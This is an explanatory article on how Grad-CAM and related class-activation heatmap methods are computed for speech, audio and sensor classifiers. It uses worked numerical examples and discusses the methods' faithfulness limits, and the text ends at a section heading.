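# Grad-CAM for audio and time-series classifiers: how class activation heatmaps are computed and what they show

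## Signal classifiers and the heatmaps drawn for them

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains a single decision of a convolutional neural network, a machine-learning model that slides small learned pattern-matchers across its input. It produces a heatmap over the input, bright where the network's internal activity supported the decision and dark elsewhere. Researchers devised it for photographs in 2016 and have since applied it to models that classify speech, other sounds and sensor readings. For these models, the heatmap marks stretches of time, either alone or along with regions of a picture.

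When a detector labels a two-second voice recording synthetic, an analyst may want to know which part led to the label, so as to listen to it again. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, built a detector for which Grad-CAM gives this kind of information. They trained it on 18,797 bona fide recordings (genuine human speech) and 163,560 spoofed ones (synthesised or converted speech). The detector gives each new recording a "bona fide" score and a "spoof" score, and Grad-CAM draws a separate curve over time for each. On speakers absent from the training data, the detector had an equal error rate of 8.5%, which is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. Some of its labels are therefore wrong, and Grad-CAM draws a heatmap whether or not the label is correct.

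### What goes in and what comes out

Sound reaches a computer as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. Speech is often recorded at 16,000 measurements per second, and at that rate the analyst's two-second recording is a list of 32,000 numbers. Some networks take this list as input, but many others take a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. Software makes a spectrogram by cutting the waveform into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measuring the energy in each frequency band of each window (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each window becomes one column of the picture, called a frame, so two seconds of sound give about 200 frames.

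Most speech systems use a mel spectrogram, which spaces its 80 or 128 frequency bands roughly as hearing does. The conversion from a frequency f in hertz is

mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700).

Sampling a signal 16,000 times per second captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and the lower half of the mel scale over that range covers only the frequencies below about 1,800 Hz. In a heatmap drawn over a mel spectrogram, a bright patch near the top therefore covers a much wider band of frequencies than a patch of the same height near the bottom.

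Sensor data already have the same form and need no conversion. An accelerometer gives three rows of numbers, one per direction of movement, and an electrocardiogram gives one row per lead. Whatever the input, the classifier outputs one number for each possible class.

### A small convolutional network, step by step

Suppose a signal has eight loudness readings: 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0. A filter is a short row of weights, here −1, 2, −1. At each reading, the network multiplies the reading by 2 and its two neighbours by −1, then adds the products. It assumes zeros past either end of the signal, which is called padding. The sum is −1 + 6 − 1 = 4 at the fourth reading and zero or negative everywhere else. A step called ReLU then turns every negative sum into zero. The result is the filter's feature map, with one cell for each position. This filter responds to peaks, and a second filter with weights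 −1, 0, 1 responds to rises.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Feature map, peak filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature map, rise filter | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Pooling then condenses each feature map. Global average pooling reduces each map to a single number, its mean, which is 0.5 in both rows of the table. This discards the timing, since a peak two readings later would have given the same mean. Any method for recovering *when* something happened therefore has to use the feature maps from before pooling.

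A final linear layer combines the means into one raw score per class, called the logit. Suppose its weights for "spoofed" are 3 for peaks and −1 for rises, and its weights for "bona fide" are −1 and 1. The spoofed logit is then 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, and the bona fide logit is 0. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which gives 0.73 for spoofed and 0.27 for bona fide. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both would not change them. This also means the probability of "spoofed" can rise just because the bona fide logit fell, so methods that explain one class usually work from its logit.

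Taylor and colleagues' detector has the same basic structure on a larger scale. It has one convolutional layer with 512 filters, averages each feature map over time, and ends in a linear layer with two logits. Training sets the weights of such filters, and nobody chooses them to match a named pattern such as a "peak".

A spectrogram or a set of sensor readings has many channels. A one-dimensional filter has separate weights for each input channel and adds the results into a single number per time step, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The resulting feature map has only a time axis, so a heatmap built on it can show when the evidence occurred but not which sensor or frequency it came from. Two-dimensional filters keep the frequency axis because they slide over a spectrogram in both time and frequency.

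Stride and receptive field also affect how precisely a heatmap can locate part of a signal. The stride is the distance a filter moves between cells. With a stride of two, the toy filter would stop at readings 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its map would have four cells. The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect a given cell. It covers three readings in the toy network and would cover five if a second layer of the same width were added on top.

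In real speech models these numbers are much larger. WavLM, the pretrained speech model that supplies the input to Taylor and colleagues' detector, begins with seven convolutional layers arranged as in the earlier model HuBERT. Their strides are 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and their filter widths are 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The strides multiply to 320, so neighbouring cells are 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, apart. The widths and strides together give each cell a receptive field of 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds. The analyst's 32,000 samples become 99 cells.

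Overlap can be far greater than that. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Stride-k Subsampling*, put the receptive field of a cell after the convolutional layers of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, at about 65 milliseconds, with cells again 20 milliseconds apart. Neighbouring cells share most of their sound, so the edge of a bright stretch in the heatmap is less sharp than the cell spacing suggests. WavLM, HuBERT and Whisper also follow their convolutions with transformer layers, which can pass information between any two positions. A cell after those layers still has a place in time, but its receptive field is in principle the entire recording.

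### Gradients

A gradient is how much a score changes per small change in a number it depends on. Increasing the 4 in the peak map by 0.08 raises the map's mean by 0.01 and the spoofed logit by 0.03, so the gradient of the spoofed logit with respect to that cell is 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375. For any cell in the rise map, the gradient is −0.125, because more activity there lowers the score. Software computes all these gradients in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training.

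All eight cells of the peak map have a gradient of 0.375, including the seven whose activation is zero. The gradient measures how strongly the score would respond to more activity in a cell, whether or not the cell is already active. Grad-CAM combines the gradients with the activations, which are also needed to locate the peak.

In the toy network, the ratio holds for a change of any size. In many real networks, which have further layers between the feature maps and the logits, it holds only near the current values. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of gradient-based heatmaps, because a gradient measures local sensitivity, which may not match what a feature contributed.

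### Where, what, and whether it mattered

People tend to read a heatmap as the reason for a model's decision, which conflates three questions: where the model found evidence, what that evidence was, and whether the model would have made the same decision without it.

A heatmap most directly shows where in the input the support for the chosen class lies. It marks the cells whose activity supported that class, and software stretches those cells to the size of the input. The location is only rough, because Grad-CAM maps have the resolution of the feature maps and not of the spectrogram, as *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) notes in a comparison of methods on machine sounds. Each heatmap is also specific to one class. A good heatmap is class-discriminative, meaning that it highlights different parts of the input when the user asks about a different class. The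 two curves that Taylor and colleagues draw for each recording can both be above zero, since a recording may contain some support for each label.

The heatmap doesn't identify what the evidence was. If the analyst's heatmap is bright over an "s" at 1.2 seconds, the cause may be the spectrum of the hiss, its length, a faint click where someone joined two clips, or background noise. Taylor and colleagues warn that highlighted speech sounds may stand in for correlated properties such as duration or pitch. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) likewise argues that audio explanations in general can pick out important regions without explaining what the hidden units encode.

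*Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) shows heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated music. The model gave one AI-made clip a probability of 0.909 of being AI-generated, and the heatmap highlighted harmonics and sharp onsets. The heatmap for an edited version of the same song also had structured highlights, partly in the middle and upper frequencies. Harmonics and onsets occur in almost any music, and the paper cautions that a high heatmap value does not make a region uniquely AI-generated.

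Viewers have to guess at what a heatmap leaves out, and there is some evidence that they guess badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), online workers looked at saliency maps, an older type of heatmap, and rated how much a picture and its caption had each mattered to an image classifier. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Listeners who can replay a highlighted second of audio may do better, but the result is a reason to distrust the feeling that a heatmap is self-explanatory. Drawing the heatmap for a different class doesn't always help either. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) shows bird pictures for which every explanation marks the head, so a viewer can't tell whether the beak,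 the colour or the outline mattered.

A heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier needed the evidence it highlights. A recording might have a flat, machine-like pitch throughout and a click at 1.2 seconds, either of which is enough for the label. The heatmap could correctly highlight the click even though the label would stay the same without it. Finding out whether the click was needed requires changing the input and running the model again, as deletion tests do.

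Even this test needs care, as the toy network shows. Its spoofed logit of 1 depends on the peak at the fourth reading. Setting that reading to zero turns the two 1s beside it into small peaks, and the logit rises to 1.375. Setting it to 1, level with its neighbours, lowers the logit to 0.5. Removing the same peak can therefore raise or lower the logit, depending on the replacement value. Taylor and colleagues have not yet run such an experiment on their detector. They list the removal of speech sounds as future work and say that Grad-CAM does not by itself establish a causal link. For now, their system shows an analyst where the highlighted regions are, and the names of the speech sounds there give some help in identifying what the detector responded to, but it does not firmly establish whether those sounds affected the decision.

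A heatmap can also be faithful, meaning that the highlighted parts drive the model's output, and still look wrong to a person. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a faithful map may show the model relying on an unwanted shortcut, and that a crisp, sensible-looking map may be unfaithful. Matching human expectations is therefore weak evidence that a map is correct.

### From photographs to signals

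Two approaches from 2013 preceded Grad-CAM. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) took the gradient of a class score with respect to every input pixel, a method now called input gradients or saliency maps. The resulting maps are detailed but, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), tend to be noisy. Perturbation methods change the input instead of using gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and tracked the classifier's output. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the feature maps instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map that depends more on the class. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while perturbation needs a new run for every patch.

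Grad-CAM builds directly on class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues posted in December 2015 and published at a conference in 2016 in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM applies to networks in which global average pooling leads straight into the final linear layer, as in the toy example. It uses that layer's weights to add the feature maps into a heatmap. The networks in the paper learned only from labels such as "hen" or "barbell", not from object positions. Still, when the heatmaps were used to draw boxes around objects, the top five guesses lacked the right class with a well-placed box for 37.1% of test images, compared with 34.2% for an earlier network trained on such boxes.

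CAM's drawback was that it required a particular architecture. To use it on a network built differently, researchers had to remove the last layers and retrain the network, which raised the classification error of VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, from 30.4% to 33.4%. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the requirement by deriving the weights from gradients, which are available in any convolutional classifier. With VGG-16 unchanged, its heatmaps located objects slightly better than CAM's, with a localization error of 56.5% against 57.2% when only the classifier's top guess was counted.

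Wang, Yan and Oates applied CAM to time series in the same year, in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They trained a network of three one-dimensional convolutional layers, with 128, 256 and 128 filters, followed by global average pooling. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 18 of 44 benchmark datasets. They chose the pooling partly to keep the number of weights down, and it also let them use CAM without adding anything to the network. The filters move one time step at a time, so the feature maps are as long as the series and the heatmap has a value for every time step. Each value draws on a receptive field of 14 steps.

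Most later variants also use a weighted sum of feature maps but differ in how they calculate the weights.

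## How Grad-CAM computes its weights and its map

CAM and Grad-CAM give the same heatmap on a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, even though Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other final layers, but its map is then only an approximation.

### Splitting a class score by position

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a one-dimensional network has feature maps of Z cells each, and write A^k(t) for the value of feature map k at cell t. After global average pooling, the linear layer multiplies the mean of each map by w_k^c, its weight for feature map k and class c, and adds over all the feature maps to get the logit:

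y^c = Σ_k w_k^c × (1/Z) Σ_t A^k(t)

This formula adds over time first and then over feature maps. The total is the same in either order, so the two sums can trade places:

y^c = (1/Z) Σ_t M^c(t), where M^c(t) = Σ_k w_k^c A^k(t)

M^c is the class activation map. It has one value per cell, and cell t contributes exactly M^c(t)/Z to the logit. The swap works because pooling and the linear layer only add numbers and multiply them by constants.

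Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum instead of a mean, so their map's values add up to the logit without being divided by Z. Wang and colleagues use the same form for time series. Zhou and colleagues also set the linear layer's bias, a constant that it adds to each logit, to zero. In a network that has biases, the cells account for the logit minus the bias, which a heatmap can't show because it isn't tied to any moment in the recording.

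### From gradients to a heatmap

Grad-CAM starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which the software stores the feature maps of one convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last such layer. Its cells respond to more class-specific patterns than those of earlier layers, and they still have positions, which fully connected layers lose. The user chooses a class c, and a backward pass from its logit gives the gradient ∂y^c/∂A^k(t) for every cell of every feature map. The average over the cells is the Grad-CAM weight:

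α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_t ∂y^c/∂A^k(t)

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L^c(t) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k(t) )

On a spectrogram with two-dimensional filters, each cell has a frequency index i and a time index j, and Z is the number of rows times the number of columns:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k(i, j)

L^c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k(i, j) )

In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) apply this form to a network that identifies speakers from spectrograms. They stretch the map to the spectrogram's size, for example by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with weighted averages of their neighbours. Then they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Each feature map has a single weight for all times and frequencies, so the weight can't show that a filter matters only in one frequency band.

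### Why the two methods agree on pooled networks

Take the pooled network again and increase one cell of feature map k by a small amount d. The map's mean rises by d/Z, and the logit rises by w_k^c × d/Z. The gradient at that cell is therefore w_k^c/Z, and it is the same at every other cell of the map. Averaging Z identical numbers changes nothing, so

α_k^c = w_k^c / Z

Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is thus the CAM map divided by Z. ReLU preserves this factor, since ReLU(x/Z) = ReLU(x)/Z. Normalisation then divides every value by the largest one, which contains the same 1/Z, so the constant cancels. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the two weights are equal, and in their appendix they include the constant and note that normalisation removes it. With Zhou and colleagues' sum pooling, the weights are equal without any constant.

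Normalisation also removes the map's original scale, so the brightest cell always has the value 1, however weak the support for the class. If every weight in the linear layer were ten times smaller, the logit would be ten times smaller but the heatmap would look the same. To compare the strength of evidence between two recordings, a reader therefore needs the values from before normalisation.

### A worked example with four cells

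Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each, A1 = (0, 2, 4, 0) and A2 = (3, 1, 0, 0). The linear layer multiplies their means by 1 and −0.5 and has no bias. The means are 1.5 and 1, so the logit is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. With Z = 4, the Grad-CAM weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and −0.5/4 = −0.125.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
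| 0.25 × A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −0.125 × A2 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Map before ReLU | −0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Map after ReLU | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 1.375 |

The Grad-CAM map before ReLU sums to the logit. CAM's map for the same input is (−1.5, 1.5, 4, 0), four times as large. Applying ReLU to CAM's map and dividing by its largest value, 4, gives (0, 0.375, 1, 0), which is the same as the Grad-CAM heatmap.

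ReLU replaced the −0.375 in cell 1, which was evidence against the class, with zero. Cell 1 now looks the same as cell 4, where neither filter responded. The remaining values sum to 1.375, so they no longer add up to the score. Cell 2 also contains some evidence against the class, but the 0.5 from A1 outweighed it before the ReLU step.

Selvaraju and colleagues added ReLU to show only what supports the chosen class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, the localization error for the boxes they drew around objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Leaving ReLU out can also make the display misleading. If software rescales the unrectified map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, the result is (0, 0.55, 1, 0.27), and the empty cell 4 appears to give weak support.

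Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, uses game theory to defend applying ReLU after the sum. Cai treats each cell as a player in a team whose payoff is the class score. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join, and a cell with a positive value raised the score. But Cai adds that the map before ReLU may be the proper explanation, since some regions count against a class. These regions are relevant for a speech detector, where an analyst may care as much about what made a recording seem genuine as about what made it seem synthetic.

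### When the final layers are not linear

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, with ReLUs between them, so no single weight connects a feature map to a logit. Selvaraju and colleagues describe α_k^c as "a partial linearization" of such a network. Grad-CAM uses the gradient to replace the relation between the feature maps and the logit with a linear function that matches it at the current values. The linearization is partial because it covers only the layers after the chosen feature maps. In Cai's derivation, it is a first-order Taylor approximation of the score.

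Adding a hidden unit to the four-cell network shows what the approximation can miss. Suppose the logit becomes 3 × ReLU(s − 0.8), where s is the old score of 1.0. The new logit is 0.6. All the gradients triple, which leaves the normalised heatmap unchanged, but the map before ReLU now sums to 3, five times the logit. Based on the gradients, lowering the 4 in A1 to 2 should reduce the logit by 1.5, but it falls by only 0.6 because the ReLU stops the hidden unit at zero. If s had been 0.7, the hidden unit would have output zero, every gradient would have been zero, and the heatmap would have been blank.

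Averaging the gradients over positions can introduce a separate error. In a pooled network, all the gradients within a feature map are equal, so the average loses nothing. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) works out two common cases in which they differ:

- **Max pooling.** Suppose the four-cell network passed on each map's largest value instead of its mean. The logit would be 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and only cells 1 and 3 would contribute to it, with −1.5 and 4. Grad-CAM would still compute the weights 0.25 and −0.125 and draw the same map as before, including 0.375 for cell 2, which now contributes nothing.
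- **Flattening.** Some networks give every cell its own weight. If the weights for A1 were (−1, −1, 1, 1) and there were no other feature map, the logit would be −2 + 4 = 2. The gradients would average to zero, and Grad-CAM would draw a blank heatmap for a class with clear support in cell 3.

Multiplying each activation by its gradient, as the later method HiResCAM does, gives the right contributions in both cases. Cai argues for averaging on the grounds that gradients at single cells may be noisy, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the input. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* accepts that averaging can help locate objects but argues that it leaves the map without a clear meaning. The max-pooling and flattening examples support that objection, at least when the map's values are read as contributions. Taylor and colleagues' speech detector avoids both errors because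 it averages over time and ends in a single linear layer.

### Which score to explain

Selvaraju and colleagues note that y^c can be any differentiable output of a network. For an image captioning model, they used the log probability of the caption. Even in an ordinary classifier, the choice of y^c can change which part of the recording the heatmap highlights.

**Logit or probability.** Let the class in the four-cell example be "spoofed", with its logit of 1.0, and add a "bona fide" class whose weights for the two means are 1 and −1. The bona fide logit is 0.5, so the network labels the recording spoofed with a probability of 0.62. The maps before ReLU depend on the target:

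| Target | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed logit | −0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| Bona fide logit | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoofed logit minus bona fide logit | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of spoofed | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap for the spoofed logit is brightest at cell 3, but the activity there raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the predicted label. The heatmap for the probability is brightest at cell 1, which counted as evidence against "spoofed" when the logit was the target. The two heatmaps differ at cell 1 because A2 lowers the spoofed logit but lowers the bona fide logit more.

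Cai proves the general rule. Before ReLU, the probability map for class c is

p^c Σ_k p^k (E^c − E^k)

where k now runs over the other classes, p is a probability, and E is the logit map of a class. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog and the probability map did not.

The gradients of a probability shrink as the model becomes certain. Cai shows a picture that a network classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10^-15, where the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, advise that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, although they prefer probabilities in general. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw barely any difference for Grad-CAM,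 as expected, because taking the logarithm multiplies every gradient by the same factor, 1/p^c, which normalisation removes.

Lerma and Lucas also object to using logits, because adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the gradients if that quantity depends on the input. In the four-cell network, adding twice the mean of A2 to both logits changes the map for "spoofed" to (1.125, 0.875, 1, 0). The brightest spot moves from cell 3 to cell 1, although the network's probabilities stay the same for every possible recording. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. The alteration badly distorted the logit heatmaps that should have located a soccer ball but left the probability heatmaps unchanged.

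For a two-class detector, using the difference between the logits avoids both problems. Its map has the same shape as the probability map but lacks the factor that shrinks as the model becomes certain, and anything added to both logits cancels. There is no equally simple fix for many classes. Cai proposes the sum of the logit and the log probability, which still gives a usable map when the model is certain but remains sensitive to a quantity added to every logit. Not all audio researchers follow the original choice of the logit. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), for example, defines the target as the probability of the speaker.

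**Predicted or true class.** When a classifier is wrong, the heatmap for the predicted class shows what supported the error, and the heatmap for the true class shows what supported the right answer. Selvaraju and colleagues drew both for misclassified photographs. Cai uses the predicted class because the true class is often unknown in practice, and because using the true class confuses the model's accuracy with the quality of the explanation. Software often defaults to the predicted class. For example, AiTLAS, an open-source toolbox for satellite images, uses the highest-scoring class if the user doesn't specify one.

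A heatmap for a class other than the predicted one needs careful reading, because a logit heatmap can look convincing even when the model has all but ruled that class out. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10^-20. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to the alteration.

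Many two-class detectors have a single logit z, which a sigmoid turns into the probability of one class, say "spoofed". The gradient of z gives the evidence for "spoofed", while the evidence for "bona fide" requires −z as the target. Code that picks the highest-scoring output always picks z because it is the only output, so when the detector classifies a recording as bona fide, the heatmap shows the evidence against that label. With a single output, the logit and the probability give the same normalised heatmap, because the sigmoid multiplies all the gradients by the same factor.

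A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Its network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the system compares the two embeddings to get a similarity score, so there is no class for Grad-CAM to explain. In *Decomposed Temporal Dynamic CNN*, Kim, Nam and Park (2022) therefore attached a classifier to a trained verification network. They trained the classifier to tell apart 630 speakers, using eight recordings of each, and used its output as the Grad-CAM target. The resulting heatmap shows what distinguishes a speaker from the other 629, which may differ from what made two particular recordings match.

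Another option is to take the gradient of the similarity itself. The usual measure, cosine similarity, divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, so it depends only on the angle between them. Ignoring length causes problems for Grad-CAM. If an embedding consists of the feature maps' means, making every activation 10% larger doesn't change the similarity, so the positive and negative values in the map must cancel exactly. For two identical recordings, the similarity is already at its maximum, so all the gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank. Leaving out the division solves these problems. In a test on bird photographs in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, leaving it out raised the share of birds that Grad-CAM located correctly from 16.7% to 48.3%.

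*Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (2020) instead uses the triplet loss, a training score that compares one input with a second from the same class and a third from a different class. Weights from a single triplet were unreliable, so the method averages them over many triplets (50 in one example). This requires other suitable inputs to form the triplets, which an analyst with only two recordings may not have.

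### Evidence against a class

Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a map of the evidence against a class, which they call a counterfactual explanation. It uses the same formulas with the sign of every gradient reversed:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_t −∂y^c/∂A^k(t)

In the four-cell example, the weights for "spoofed" become −0.25 and 0.125, and the map after ReLU is (0.375, 0, 0, 0), which is the part that ReLU discarded earlier. Normalisation would raise the 0.375 to 1 and make it look as strong as the evidence in favour, so the two maps need a common scale when shown side by side.

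According to Selvaraju and colleagues, removing what lies in these regions would make the model more confident in the class. This holds for the class's logit, but not always for its probability. Setting the 3 in A2 to zero raises the "spoofed" logit from 1.0 to 1.375, but it raises the "bona fide" logit more, from 0.5 to 1.25, so the probability of "spoofed" falls from 0.62 to 0.53. Evidence against one class also need not be evidence for the other. The negated map for "spoofed" marks cell 1, while the ordinary map for "bona fide" is brightest at cell 3. The two maps are guaranteed to match only in a detector with a single output.

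### The original results on images

In a box-drawing test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum. With one guess per picture, Grad-CAM had a slightly lower error than CAM (56.51% against 57.20%), but with five guesses CAM had the lower error (45.14% against 46.41%).

Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map on a pooled network, so the difference between these figures comes more from the two networks than from the two methods. CAM required a retrained VGG-16, which made more classification errors than the original, and a wrong class counts as a localization error. Of the images each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM placed the box well in about 62% and CAM in about 64%.

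Accurate bounding boxes are also weak evidence that a heatmap explains the classifier well. In the experiments that also tested removing ReLU, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced each gradient with its absolute value, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. Localization error still fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test rarely penalises a map for highlighting the wrong object.

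"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" describes a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After more pictures of female doctors and male nurses were added, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

To measure faithfulness, the Grad-CAM researchers ranked the patches of a picture by how much covering each one changed the class score, then compared this with the ranking in the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods. But 0.254 is a low correlation, and its square means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation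 in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from the covering test, because its results depend on patch size. The researchers tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels across, and judged 35 a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance.

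## Other ways to weigh the feature maps

As the flattening example showed, Grad-CAM can miss evidence when positive and negative gradients cancel in its average. Suppose a network has one feature map, A = (4, 0, 0, 0), and a dense (fully connected) layer multiplies its cells by 1, −1, 0 and 0. The logit is 4, all of it from cell 1. The gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map. Multiplying activations by gradients cell by cell gives the correct map, (4, 0, 0, 0).

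### Where cancellation can happen

Global average pooling makes all the gradients within a feature map equal, so they cannot cancel when averaged, however many layers follow the pooling. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as image networks that end in this pooling and one linear layer. On these networks, multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

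Cancellation can happen in networks like VGG-16, where a dense layer has a separate weight for every cell. Averaging can also mislead without producing a blank map. If the dense weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), the network ignores cells 3 and 4. For the feature map (1, 1, 2, 0), the averaged gradient is 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is brightest at cell 3. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found this kind of error in a trained image classifier. They built the classifier so that it could not use the lower part of a picture, and still saw positive heatmap values there. They conclude that most CAM-based methods can make this mistake.

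Speech models have a version of this problem. Many speaker-recognition networks, including the one in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, summarise each feature map by its mean and standard deviation over time. Raising a cell that is above the mean increases the standard deviation, and raising one below the mean reduces it. Across the map, the gradients of the standard deviation always add up to zero. For the map (4, 0, 0, 0), the standard deviation is 1.73 and its gradients are 0.43, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map, so when it uses the layer just before this pooling, its weights leave out the standard deviation, even if the classifier relies on it. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead keeps the standard deviation's contribution, giving (1.73, 0, 0, 0).

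### HiResCAM and Layer-CAM

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin introduced, skips the averaging. Write g_k^c(t) for the gradient ∂y^c/∂A^k(t). The map is

L^c(t) = ReLU( Σ_k g_k^c(t) A^k(t) )

It needs one forward and one backward pass, like Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin prove that it is faithful for networks in which a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer computes

y^c = b^c + Σ_t Σ_k w_k^c(t) A^k(t)

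where b^c is the bias. The gradient at a cell is w_k^c(t), so the HiResCAM value before ReLU is exactly what the layer added to the logit for that cell. A positive value means that the cell raised the score, and all the values together sum to the logit minus the bias.

The proof doesn't extend to networks with more layers after the feature maps. In the earlier example with a hidden unit, HiResCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM, with values that sum to five times the logit. Even where the proof holds, it applies to whole cells, and a cell may depend on a long stretch of sound. HiResCAM doesn't show which part of that stretch mattered.

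Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, using two networks that they had altered to avoid global average pooling. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on one network, 29.4% against 28.9% on the other). For most classes, online workers also judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Yet HiResCAM's maps were the ones proven correct for these networks. A correct map can extend beyond the object, because a classifier may recognise a train, for example, partly from the tracks. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a model had used the heart and body wall to predict two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

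Layer-CAM also has a separate weight for each cell, but it sets negative gradients to zero:

L^c(t) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(g_k^c(t)) A^k(t) )

Suppose two feature maps have activations of 2 and 3 in the same cell, with gradients of 1 and −1. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds the results to get 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Layer-CAM drops the −3 and gives the cell a value of 2, so it can highlight a cell whose activity lowered the score overall. Layer-CAM can also differ from CAM on a pooled network. In the earlier example with two feature maps, it would give cell 2 a value of 0.5 instead of 0.375.

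HiResCAM's guarantee applies only at the last convolutional layer, whereas Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce usable maps from earlier layers too, because these have finer resolution. A single weight for each feature map works poorly in those layers. For example, an early filter that responds to onsets may be active at every onset in a recording, and one weight can't separate the onsets that support the class from those that don't.

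### Grad-CAM++ and repeated sounds

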